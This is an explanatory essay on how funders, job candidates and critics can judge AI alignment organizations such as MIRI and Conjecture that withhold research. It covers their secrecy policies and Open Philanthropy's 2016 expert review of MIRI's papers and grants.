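# Judging alignment organizations whose research is unpublished or undisclosed

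## Why these organizations were hard to judge

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Much of the early work came from small nonprofits and start-ups outside the universities, funded by philanthropists or investors. Some of these groups published little. Others published on blogs and forums instead of in journals, and a few announced that they would keep most of their results private because they feared that an insight into safe AI might also help somebody build dangerous AI sooner. Outsiders still had to decide whether the work was good. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and Conjecture in London both put a secrecy policy in writing and became test cases for how to assess such groups.

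In most sciences an outsider can rely on peer review, in which independent specialists assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Reviewers accept some bad papers and reject some good ones, so acceptance is only modest evidence of quality, but an outsider can use it with little effort. It means that somebody with the right training and no stake in the result has read the argument, looked for mistakes and thought it good enough for that venue. Publication also requires a full write-up, which later readers can check or build on. Peer review is much less help in judging whether a question was worth asking. A theorem about reasoning can be correct and new without helping safety, and a reviewer for a logic conference has no particular reason to consider whether it helps.

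### Two research groups and a funder

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, it spent several years mainly explaining the problem of AI safety to the public and to intellectuals, then changed its name in 2013 and turned to technical research. Its main programme was Agent Foundations, a mathematical agenda on how an ideal reasoning agent would work. This programme produced logical induction, a 2016 result on assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The institute was small, with a budget of about $2 million in 2016. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy change were now the top priority, though some technical research would continue.

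Conjecture is younger and has a different legal form. Conjecture (2022) introduced the company in April 2022 as a start-up founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. The founders and most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, an online collective that built open-source language models, or from independent research. The founders chose to run a for-profit company that sold products, and they kept complete control while taking venture capital from investors such as Nat Friedman, the Collison brothers and Sam Bankman-Fried. The first research agenda covered new ways of thinking about large language models, the models' internal workings, and the history of alignment ideas. In late 2022 the company moved to cognitive emulation (CoEm), which aims to build bounded systems that reason in human-like steps.

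Open Philanthropy was the largest funder discussed here. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and said then that it had given over $4 billion with Good Ventures and had supported AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to the same announcement, when the goal is something like a lower probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly, its staff choose grants by setting intermediate goals, comparing candidates qualitatively and ranking them. A grant to an alignment group would have required this kind of judgment even if the group had published all its work.

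### Published without review, unpublished, and withheld

People who complain about "secret" research often run together three conditions that leave an outsider in quite different positions.

Work may be public but not peer reviewed, in which case a judge needs the time and expertise to read it, or has to pay a specialist to do so. Work may also be unpublished because the researchers ran out of time, lost interest, or found nothing worth writing up. A judge can ask for it, and a refusal or a thin reply is informative. If the researchers withhold work under a stated policy, however, a judge who asks will get the same answer whether or not there is any work to withhold.

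Before 2018 MIRI's output was a mixture of reviewed, unreviewed, unfinished and confidential work. When Open Philanthropy evaluated the institute in 2016, MIRI sent it five results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. One was a reviewed paper in the proceedings of a conference on theorem proving. Two were finished papers on arXiv, an open repository that does not review what it hosts, and one was an unfinished draft. The last was logical induction, which nobody had yet written up and which MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential for the time being.

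Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) pointed out that AI researchers routinely posted their papers on arXiv before review. MIRI had a further reason for staying out of journals. In a footnote to the 2018 policy announcement, its executive director, Nate Soares, complained that AI had no venue for the kind of result he cared about, in which researchers report that they used to be confused about some question and are now slightly less so. He wrote that such a result usually sounds obvious once stated. Open Philanthropy had also found MIRI's work hard to evaluate. MIRI's priorities were unusual and its work often fell within no academic subfield, so few people clearly had the background to judge it.

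From November 2018, MIRI's policy was to withhold most of its research, but some work was unpublished for other reasons. In the announcement of that policy, Soares mentioned that he had solved the original version of a problem on the Agent Foundations list. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", since he was not putting much time into writing papers, so this result was delayed rather than withheld. Seven years later, it was still easy to confuse withholding with other reasons for not publishing. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a reader asked for a cost breakdown of the projects that were safe to describe, and for whatever MIRI could reveal about any that were too dangerous, such as the working hours spent and the general type of project. A MIRI employee replied that the institute had gone closed-by-default years earlier for fear of speeding up AI,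 but that this was not why it published no exhaustive list of outputs and spending.

Conjecture combined public posts with withheld work from the day it launched. It named the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, as its main outlet, which meant publishing without journal-style peer review. It also described its model as "non-disclosure-by-default", with an internal check on everything it shared, but did not publish detailed rules for more than three months. Outsiders could judge MIRI partly by several years of work from before its nondisclosure policy, but Conjecture as a company had no earlier record, so they could see only the posts that had passed its check.

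### MIRI's policy of November 2018

MIRI announced its "nondisclosed-by-default" policy on Thanksgiving 2018, in a strategy post under Soares's name. MIRI wrote that from then on, most results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", usually based on a specific expected benefit for safety. Axios called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about openness in AI.

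Soares gave five short reasons for keeping MIRI's research private, and only two of them concern danger. The other three were that MIRI was in a hurry, that its half-formed ideas would not help outsiders much, and that its researchers would work faster if they did not have to explain and defend their intuitions to a wide audience. He compared the half-formed ideas to Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most scientists could skip until Maxwell had turned them into a few equations.

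The remaining reasons concerned capabilities, meaning how powerful AI systems are, regardless of whether they are safe. Insights into alignment might also advance capabilities, and researchers who worried about this shied away from whole lines of thought. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and examine its dangers only when somebody proposed publishing it. Soares reported that researchers at closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside, said they could think more freely. This evidence is the researchers' own account, which is a reasonable basis for a small group to decide how to work but a poor one for outsiders to judge whether the thinking improved.

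He argued that nobody could tell in advance whether a finding would be dangerous, though he did not claim that MIRI had already found anything that was. Some theory resembles interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds to keep track of errors and does not make computers faster. If the work was of this kind, he thought MIRI ought to publish as widely as possible. Other theory resembles probability theory, which is not enough by itself to distinguish a cat picture from any other picture but was central to how people discovered machine learning. Since it might take years to learn which kind of insight MIRI had, he favoured "potentially very long delays" before publishing.

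Much of this list has nothing to do with hazard, so a group that followed it would go quiet even if it had found nothing anyone could misuse. Judges therefore shouldn't take MIRI's silence after 2018 as a sign that it had made powerful discoveries or that it had made none.

MIRI said it expected keeping research private to make it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations. It also expected to get less useful feedback from scientists elsewhere. Prospective donors would see less of the work, so they would find it harder to know whether it was worth supporting. Soares thought workshops, internships and personal conversations could reduce the recruiting problem, but he listed the donors' difficulty among the problems that MIRI would probably face in full.

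He also explained that the institute had not done this years earlier because it had needed money more and had put more weight on outreach. By 2018 funding was less of a bottleneck, which means MIRI became less open about its research at about the point when it could manage without convincing some donors. This was sensible planning from MIRI's point of view, but a donor might reasonably find it uncomfortable, because having to keep persuading strangers is one ordinary check on a nonprofit.

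The new research would have been hard to assess even if fully disclosed. Soares listed some themes, including new foundations for optimization as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's neural networks. He added that much of the code was in the programming language Haskell and that MIRI would keep the technical details private for now. He guessed that most people outside MIRI would think the work was of academic interest at best. The evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

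### Conjecture's policy of July 2022

Conjecture's rules are much more detailed, and the company published almost the whole text. An infohazard is information whose spread could cause harm. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (29 July 2022) covers only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. It explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. Code or a theory for training neural networks faster counts as an infohazard. So does the fact that Conjecture uses, or is interested in using, an already published speed-up technique, because revealing this would draw attention to the technique.

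Conjecture's staff classify each project as secret, private, or public. Only individuals on a written list may know about a secret project. Staff may discuss a private one with members of named groups, such as another alignment organization, and a public one with anybody. Any new project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" starts as secret. Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", has access to everything. A private project can become public only if all its members agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves. Conjecture was still looking for those outsiders when it published the policy, and was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, among others. The outsiders would have judged only whether release was safe, so even this rule didn't give anyone outside Conjecture the job of judging the quality of the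 research.

The company's main argument for dividing projects up, even among its own staff, was that leaks become more likely as more people know a secret. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99 to the power of 30, or 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The calculation wrongly assumes that colleagues act independently, but the conclusion is right.

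Conjecture also gave reasons for making the policy public. Announcing the principle would make the company accountable, since it could be shamed for breaking it. Conjecture also hoped that other organizations would adopt similar rules, so that their researchers could talk to each other more freely, and that criticism would lead to better versions. These are good reasons, but this accountability covers only leaks. Outsiders could in principle catch Conjecture disclosing too much, but the rules would not help them find out that a secret project had made no progress.

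Conjecture's policy left outsiders knowing less than MIRI's did about how much research was hidden. MIRI told everyone that most of its results would stay internal, so readers knew roughly how small the public share was. At Conjecture, ideally, nobody without a need to know would learn even how many secret projects existed. Staff who were asked directly were to be open that a policy of hiding things existed, but they were advised that it is mostly easier and safer to "avoid implying the existence of infohazards" and to talk about other work. They were also to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible, which leaves fewer written records for anyone who might later get permission to see them. Readers of Conjecture's public posts therefore could not tell whether they were seeing most of the company's research or a small part of it.

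### What silence shows

When a group releases nothing, outsiders cannot tell why. The group may be doing valuable work that it is right to hide, or it may have failed to produce anything fit to publish. Its members may be fooling themselves, since people like to believe they have important secrets and have fewer chances to learn otherwise if they never show their work to a sceptic. They may also be doing something they would not want others to see.

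Funders risk making mistakes whether or not they support secret research. A funder who supports anyone claiming that their work is vital and has to stay secret will sooner or later fund a charlatan, because anyone can make that claim. Refusing to fund any work that can't be seen gives honest researchers a motive to publish dangerous ideas to win grants, or to avoid risky questions that somebody ought to study. A rule of counting only public output is hard to cheat, but it has the same problem as refusing, because a secretive group scores near zero however good its work is.

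How much should silence count, then? It depends on what a good group and a bad group would each have done, and an invented example makes this easier to see. None of the numbers come from a real organization. Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that a certain group is productive. Among groups that normally publish, suppose that 10% of the productive ones and 70% of the unproductive ones release nothing in a given year. The group releases nothing. By Bayes' rule the probability that it is productive is now

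$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.70} = 0.125,$$

or 12.5%. One quiet year has done severe damage to its reputation, and rightly.

Now give the same group a secrecy policy, under which 95% of productive groups and 98% of unproductive ones release nothing. The same silence gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 0.492.$$

The estimate has hardly moved from 50%. Five consecutive years of silence would lower it only to about 46%, if each year is treated as separate evidence.

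By the same arithmetic, two observers can keep disagreeing about the group without either making a mistake. Someone who began the quiet year 80% confident in the group ends it at 79.5%, and someone who began at 20% ends at 19.5%. If the group had published as usual, both would have changed their estimates a lot, and a run of good papers would have brought them closer together.

With these numbers, a released result would still raise an estimate of 50% to about 71%. But the group would release one in only 3.5% of years, and the group would pick the result.

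An organization chooses its nondisclosure policy, and that choice may itself be evidence, which the reasoning so far has ignored. Productive groups have more to protect, but unproductive ones have more to gain from an excuse. If 20% of productive groups and 10% of unproductive ones adopt such a policy, then adoption and a silent year together raise the probability that a group is productive from 50% to about 66%. If the rates are swapped, it falls to about 33%. Nobody has good figures for these rates, so an observer has to rely on the circumstances. MIRI adopted its policy after years of open work and gave reasons that fit its long-standing worries, which is some evidence against the policy being a convenient excuse. It also did so when it needed donors less, which is consistent with either explanation. Conjecture announced its nondisclosure default at launch, before it had much to protect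 or hide as a company, so the choice is probably weak evidence about how productive it would be.

When an organization keeps its research secret, a large donor could read the work and vouch for it to smaller donors. Outsiders could also rely on the character of the people involved, or hope that employees would report misconduct without revealing technical secrets. Each of these approaches requires someone to judge people instead of the research.

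### What each judge had to decide

A funder can express partial confidence through the size of a grant. In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought one could make a case for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose the amount it felt would most accurately signal its attitude. Other donors read such signals, so the amount also served as a public judgment of MIRI. After MIRI adopted its secrecy policy, Open Philanthropy had to choose an amount again, with less of MIRI's work to examine. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a two-year grant made that February, which totaled $2,652,500 after an addition in November.

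A job candidate has few options between joining and declining, and risks years of a career where a funder risks part of a budget. The candidate will eventually see at least some of the hidden work, but only after taking the job. Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements, and an intentional breach of the policy meant dismissal, so the people who knew the most about its research were restricted in what they could tell later candidates.

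Critics have to decide what to say publicly about a group, and how firmly. They can fairly judge its public work, but if they generalize from that to all of its work, they may be wrong in a way no reader can detect, and the group can't correct them without revealing what it promised to keep secret. Staying silent to avoid this risk leaves the next donor or applicant with no earlier assessment to use.

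## Expert review of papers: Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment of MIRI

The most direct way to judge unreviewed research is to pay qualified people to read it. Open Philanthropy did this with MIRI in 2016, two years before the nondisclosure policy, because it had struggled to evaluate MIRI's work and expected other donors to want a frank assessment. Most of the results under review were already written up as papers, but anyone judging MIRI after 2018 could not count on having papers to read.

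### How the review worked

At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favored work by newer staff when selecting the five results. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher would likely produce, since a large grant would pay for several. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano might have worked on, because he was one of its reviewers.

Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, was one of four technical advisors. The others were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, as MIRI (2016) listed them when it announced the grant. Two advisors reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Three of the papers got two outside reviewers each. The fourth, on theorem proving, got only one, because few people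 had the background to assess it. (That makes seven reviews from eight reviewers, and Open Philanthropy did not explain the difference.)

No outsider reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, which was still confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, heard a presentation on it and wrote reviews of the presentation.

The outside reviewers and the advisors had different tasks, which Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, described in an email that Soares (2016) reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. Outside reviewers were to say whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning "under deductive limitations", meaning reasoning by somebody who can't work out everything that follows from what they know. They did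 not have to consider AI risk. The advisors were to judge how far each paper advanced MIRI's agenda, regardless of whether the agenda was any good, and then to what extent more work of the same kind would help with AI risk. Ordinary peer review seldom includes anything like this second task.

Dewey separately spent about 100 hours studying the agenda. At the end, he, Beckstead, the executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to compare impressions. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) publishes five outside reviews and four by advisors. One of the four advisors did not give permission to publish, and the reviews of an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy stayed private.

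### What the papers tried to do

Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty. In ordinary probability theory, a reasoner is assumed to know every logical consequence of what they know. Nobody knows the digit of pi at position 10<sup>100</sup>, but its value follows from the definition of pi, so in this theory the probability that it is 7 must be either 0 or 1. A sensible person would say about one in ten. MIRI wanted a theory that allowed this answer and still obeyed some rules.

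*Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Soares, was about making probabilities follow rules that come from logic. For example, if two statements exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true should be the sum of their separate probabilities. No computer program can assign fully coherent probabilities to every statement of arithmetic, so the goal was a program whose probabilities become coherent in the limit. If $M(n, f)$ is the program's estimate of the probability of statement $f$ at stage $n$, then $M(n, f)$ must converge to a value $\Pr(f)$ as $n$ grows, and these values must be coherent. The estimates must also behave well along a sequence of different statements in which each implies the next. The paper proved that a program with these properties exists.

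*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, is about a forecaster that learns from patterns to predict the results of longer and longer computations, and has to wait longer and longer for the answers. Online learning is the study of prediction from a stream of data, and its usual aim is to do nearly as well as the best member of a pool of forecasters. Nobody can guarantee this without a limit on the delays. One reviewer gave a quick argument for this. If the $n$th answer takes about $\exp(n)$ steps to arrive, then by time $T$ the forecaster has seen only about $\log T$ answers, far too few to tell which members of the pool to trust. The authors therefore assumed that one forecaster in the pool makes the best possible predictions from the evidence so far, and gave an algorithm whose performance approaches that forecaster's.

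According to Soares, the simple methods in these two papers, one for respecting logical relationships and the other for learning patterns, turned out to be incompatible, and attempts to get the advantages of both led to logical induction. Kosoy's draft, *Optimal Predictors*, approached the same subject differently. It proposed a Bayesian notion of an approximation algorithm for questions whose exact answers take too much computation to find.

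The remaining paper, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about systems that reason about themselves. Suppose a program installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is sound. The new version will do the same with its own successor, so the program has to reason about proofs made by something very like itself. Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency, which seems to rule this out. The known workaround is to have each level of the system prove the soundness of a slightly weaker level below it. Fallenstein and Kumar built this into HOL, a logic in which computers check proofs, by assuming that some extremely large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. If assuming $n$ of these sets is enough to prove a statement inside the embedded copy of the logic, the statement is also true outside it, provided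 that $n+1$ of them exist. A system that starts with a bigger assumption can therefore prove a longer line of successors sound.

### What the reviewers found

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the best received. Its outside reviewer knew of no earlier system that supported an arbitrarily deep tower of this kind of reasoning in a general-purpose, machine-checked logic. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, and that this one had taken less than a year of combined work. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and had apparently not built the checker inside HOL that such a program would need. Both advisors were less enthusiastic, mostly for reasons unrelated to the paper's quality. They expected practical AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and probabilities instead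 of by proving theorems, so this obstacle might never come up. One still rated the paper about as promising as other safety research, and the other rated it less promising than usual but called it the most impressive MIRI work he or she knew of.

*Inductive Coherence* got weaker reviews. One outside reviewer thought the theorems were correct but could not see why these properties mattered. The algorithm's running time was doubly exponential, which would make it hopeless in practice, and a decision-maker who stopped it early probably could not tell how far its estimate was from the final value. The same reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and remarked that the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", then advised readers to take this with a huge grain of salt. The second outside reviewer was not very impressed either, but called significance largely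 subjective and asked for natural examples in which the new algorithm did better than older ones.

The advisor whose review of this paper is public found it better written than most conference submissions. The advisor doubted that guarantees about what a system will *eventually* do have much bearing on safety, since a real system has limited time to compute before it acts. The advisor cited double Q-learning, a fix for a popular training method that systematically overestimates future rewards, as a model of useful work. The advisor also thought it very possible that he or she had misjudged the result.

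The paper on delays received the harshest reviews. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depended on. This reviewer concluded that the paper had not established its result, though the proof could probably be repaired with considerable effort. The other outside reviewer wrote that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. An advisor saw no substantial technical contribution in the paper.

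These two outside reviewers disagreed on matters of fact that specialists ought to be able to settle. The first listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback and complained that MIRI had misdescribed one and missed another, both of which already covered some cases of unbounded delay. The second knew of no other paper on unbounded delays and thought the setup was so new that the paper did not need to build on earlier work. The first thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to replicate the results and a month or two to write them up properly, which is much longer than a day or two. Both thought the paper was unimportant, and that shared judgment is the one worth relying on. A funder who had hired only one reviewer would have formed a quite different view of the paper's originality depending on which one it hired.

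Based on the reviews, Open Philanthropy described the work as technically nontrivial but unimpressive. It called Fallenstein and Kumar's paper a notable exception and the reviews of Kosoy's draft "very mixed." When it asked the advisors to judge the batch as a whole, they said it was roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and they expected a supervised student to do substantially better. Readers remembered this comparison, but it covered five results that MIRI had picked partly to show what newer staff could do, so it does not measure the output of an institute with a budget of $2 million a year.

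Overall, Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on Agent Foundations and, more tentatively, that the agenda had less potential to reduce risk than other research it might fund.

### Why MIRI still received $500,000

A favourable review could have brought MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers and stop prioritising fundraising. Open Philanthropy instead recommended $500,000 for one year, and its case for this smaller grant hardly relied on the papers.

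Part of the case for funding MIRI rested on doubt about the review itself. MIRI had worked on these problems for years when few others did, and it was hard to find people who were clearly qualified to judge the results. Christiano had thought about such questions for longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, possibly because he understood the problem better. If the work was worth more than it looked, support would matter a lot, since universities and government agencies were unlikely to fund it. A funder should be careful with this argument, because it favours any group whose work is obscure enough. Christiano's optimism makes the argument stronger here, although he had also collaborated with MIRI.

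Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with increasing the number of careful researchers working on AI safety, mostly without drawing them away from the leading AI laboratories. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about how hard safety would be, and Open Philanthropy wanted some people in the field to focus on how standard approaches could go wrong. Some MIRI staff had begun a second agenda closer to mainstream machine learning, which might turn out better than the first. MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its earlier results.

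Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with writing in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that the institute deserved some support for this work. MIRI had also given substantial early help to two other groups that Open Philanthropy funded, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, which suggested that it might do unexpected good again. Open Philanthropy added that MIRI shared its values and could use money right away.

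The last reason for the grant was the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy thought this warranted a "participation grant", the kind of payment GiveWell made to charities for taking part in its evaluations. It estimated that MIRI had put in several times as much effort as charities usually did for such a payment. This would not have justified the full amount, but it was a sensible consideration, because a group that expects a bad review has little reason to cooperate with a time-consuming evaluation unless somebody compensates it.

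Open Philanthropy weighed all this against the papers and some complaints about MIRI's conduct. It believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It was also concerned that only one recently hired researcher, Taylor, had much hands-on experience with machine learning.

The resulting sum was similar to what Open Philanthropy expected to give strong academic researchers in the field, though not the very strongest. Open Philanthropy said the research alone did not put MIRI on a level with those researchers. There was a strong chance it would renew its support after a year, but it was unlikely to continue beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

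### What MIRI predicted, and how it replied

Before the papers went out for review, Beckstead asked Soares to predict the reviews so that Open Philanthropy could decide in advance how to interpret them. Soares gave odds for each paper. The table compares his odds for the outside reviewers with what they reported.

| Paper | "Bad" | "Meh" | "Good" | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unimpressed reviews |
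| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two negative reviews, one reporting gaps in the proofs |
| *Optimal Predictors* (Kosoy's draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews, from advisors and outsiders together |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 25% | 65% | 10% | One strongly positive review |

He had also predicted the reviewers' reasons. He expected most readers of *Inductive Coherence* to find the mathematics correct but not see whether it was hard or what problem it solved, as had already happened with reviewers for an AI conference. He predicted that readers of the paper on delays would complain that it ignored standard simplifications from online learning, and they did. His mistakes were giving the best-received paper only a 10% chance of a good review and saying he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws.

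Before the reviews, Open Philanthropy also received excerpts from an email to Soares in which Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, took a more radical position. He argued that progress at this stage meant getting clear about a problem. His example was an AI system with an off switch. Someone who only jokes that holding the switch might be dangerous has not yet seen that making the system indifferent to being switched off is an open technical problem. He counted stating that problem clearly as progress, even if the first solution failed. Yudkowsky expected any technique that eventually worked to have a very simple core, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem. He wrote that where MIRI's current solution looked hard, this was a sign that the researchers were "flailing around".

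There is some truth in this, since many good ideas look obvious afterwards. But it makes difficulty useless as a sign of quality, and taken strictly, it would count against Fallenstein and Kumar, whose paper impressed reviewers partly because so few people could have written it. A reviewer can still check whether a paper states an open problem clearly enough for a competent reader to see why it matters. The published reviews suggest that MIRI's papers often did not do this. The theorem-prover paper barely mentioned AI safety, and *Inductive Coherence* did not mention it at all, so the advisors had to guess at the connection.

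MIRI called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. In his detailed comments, Soares agreed with almost all of the review that had estimated a graduate student could do the work in a day or two. He also wrote that neither of the two papers behind logical induction was particularly compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in the relation between them, and he had thought of them as a single result, but the review forms dealt with one paper at a time.

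Soares disputed other criticisms. He considered a doubly exponential running time progress because the existing theories of ideal reasoning could not run on any computer at all. When an advisor declined to credit one idea in the theorem-prover paper, saying it had not appeared in peer-reviewed work, Soares pointed out that it had, at a conference in 2014. He admitted that the proof of the faulty lemma was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications defending the steps in question.

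One exchange shows how hard it can be for a lay donor to use such a record. A reviewer asked why the paper did not use the simplest method in online learning, which averages the forecasters and gives more weight to those who have done well. Soares answered that one section of the paper constructs an example in which this method fails, but the other outside reviewer had doubted that section's argument. Either someone is wrong or they misunderstood each other, and only a reader who can do the mathematics can tell which.

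### Were these the right papers?

The argument continued that autumn on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the comments on MIRI's annual fundraising post. One commenter, Gregory, was surprised that MIRI had submitted some of its technically weaker papers. Because its thin publication record had already made people worry about quality, he would have sent whatever looked best by academic standards.

Soares replied that Open Philanthropy had few papers to choose from. MIRI had released only ten papers directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, and Open Philanthropy had several constraints of its own. To impress reviewers, he might have replaced the two papers behind logical induction with one by Andrew Critch on cooperation between programs and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. MIRI had submitted the second. Soares had put its chance of a good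 review at 40% or more, higher than for any of the papers under review, and a leading AI conference accepted it that year. Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria. Soares did not say which, but the paper drew on work Christiano had co-written, so the rule against conflicts of interest may have excluded it.

He also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had misunderstood why he gave the papers such low odds. They thought he meant that the outside reviews would be weak evidence but the advisors' reviews would still count. He had meant that the papers themselves were weak evidence of MIRI's technical ability, whoever read them. The proof in the paper on delays had taken less than a week. In his view, the impressive part was Garrabrant's earlier insight that the best theory of ideal reasoning at the time lacked two abilities, and that the obvious ways of adding them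 conflicted. The reviewers had mostly judged the much easier step that followed, turning a clear idea into a formal proof.

This may well be true, but a group with few results might say the same. Beckstead's request for predictions was a good guard against after-the-fact excuses, and Soares put his low odds on record before the reviews. But those odds don't establish that the insight was valuable.

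### Can a predicted bad review count against MIRI?

MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that without a lot of back-and-forth, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If this is right, an unimpressed review is almost no evidence of a lack of progress. Open Philanthropy recorded the warning and went ahead with the reviews because it saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as talking at length to MIRI's staff.

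Soares's odds make it possible to put a number on the problem. He believed in the work, so his figures can stand in for the chance of each verdict *if MIRI was making good progress*. On that assumption *Inductive Coherence* had an 80% chance of falling short of "good", and the paper on delays had a 92% chance. Now suppose, as harshly as possible, that a group making no progress would *never* get a good review. An observer who started at 50% and treated the two verdicts as independent would arrive at

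$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80 \times 0.92}{0.5 \times 0.80 \times 0.92 + 0.5 \times 1 \times 1} \approx 0.42.$$

Both papers considered so far were poorly received, which lowers the estimate by eight points, to 42%. The good review of Fallenstein and Kumar could more than offset this drop. If a group making no progress had a 5% chance of such a review, against Soares's 10%, the estimate would rise to about 60%. It would stay at 42% if a skilled logician could earn the same praise without advancing MIRI's agenda, which is quite possible. Soares said that MIRI had picked the paper mainly for the theorem-proving work of Kumar, a major contributor to HOL.

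An observer doesn't have to accept Soares's odds, though. Someone who thinks good work of this sort would convince qualified strangers half the time should go from 50% to 20% after the same two verdicts. Most of the dispute about the reviews is over how often good work would convince such reviewers.

Soares's other forecasts suggest that it wasn't as low as MIRI's general warning implied. He gave the grain-of-truth paper a chance of 40% or more with the same sort of reader, so he did not think reviewers would miss the value of everything MIRI did. He also gave *Inductive Coherence* a 45% chance that the advisors would call it good progress on MIRI's own terms. In the only advisor's review that was published, the advisor wrote that it did little to address the problem. Under the same harsh assumption, an observer who started at 50% would drop to about 35% on that review alone, a larger drop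 than both sets of outside reviews would cause together. Open Philanthropy therefore had good reason, by Soares's own figures, to rely on its advisors.

There is also some evidence that the back-and-forth mattered. After talking to the other reviewers, the advisor who reviewed the paper on delays added a note describing a connection he or she had not appreciated before, between logical uncertainty and a familiar problem in machine learning. If a system uses a family of models large enough to contain the truth, its remaining errors come from too little computation, and a theory of those errors would be valuable. MIRI had said that more conversation would lead to this kind of new understanding, but the advisor's rating of the paper stayed low.

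Gregory thought the number was high. The review had included two people who had worked with MIRI, 100 hours of Dewey's time and outside experts, and he found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing. He wrote that blaming the outcome on a failure to understand made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". The judgment that the work was unimpressive troubled him more than doubts about the agenda's relevance, because he wanted people to try different approaches. He thought the comparison with a graduate student was harsh, given how MIRI and Open Philanthropy had chosen the papers. But other signs of quality, such as academic endorsements and collaborations with industry, were also scarce, and most of the reasons for the grant were unrelated to the research.

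Soares took responsibility for part of the gap. He had assumed that Dewey was following him until a write-up partway through revealed many misunderstandings. He also called Gregory's scepticism a reasonable position for a risk-averse donor.

Other donors may have drawn the same conclusion. With four days left in the fundraiser, MIRI had raised about $384,000, which Soares estimated was 35–60% of what he would have expected based on past years. The fundraiser closed at $589,248, short of its $750,000 target, and gifts in November and December made up the difference. Gregory suspected that a mixed review from a respected funder had made people less enthusiastic. Soares worried that donors were leaving Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI or had taken its grant as a signal to give less. Nobody established the cause, and a single fundraiser is hard to compare with the two MIRI ran in 2015.

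### The renewal of October 2017

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the first grant and close to the level Open Philanthropy had turned down in 2016. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), it was by far the largest contribution the institute had ever received. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, usually the most it liked to provide, so that grantees stayed independent. It made MIRI a further grant in 2019 to supplement this one.

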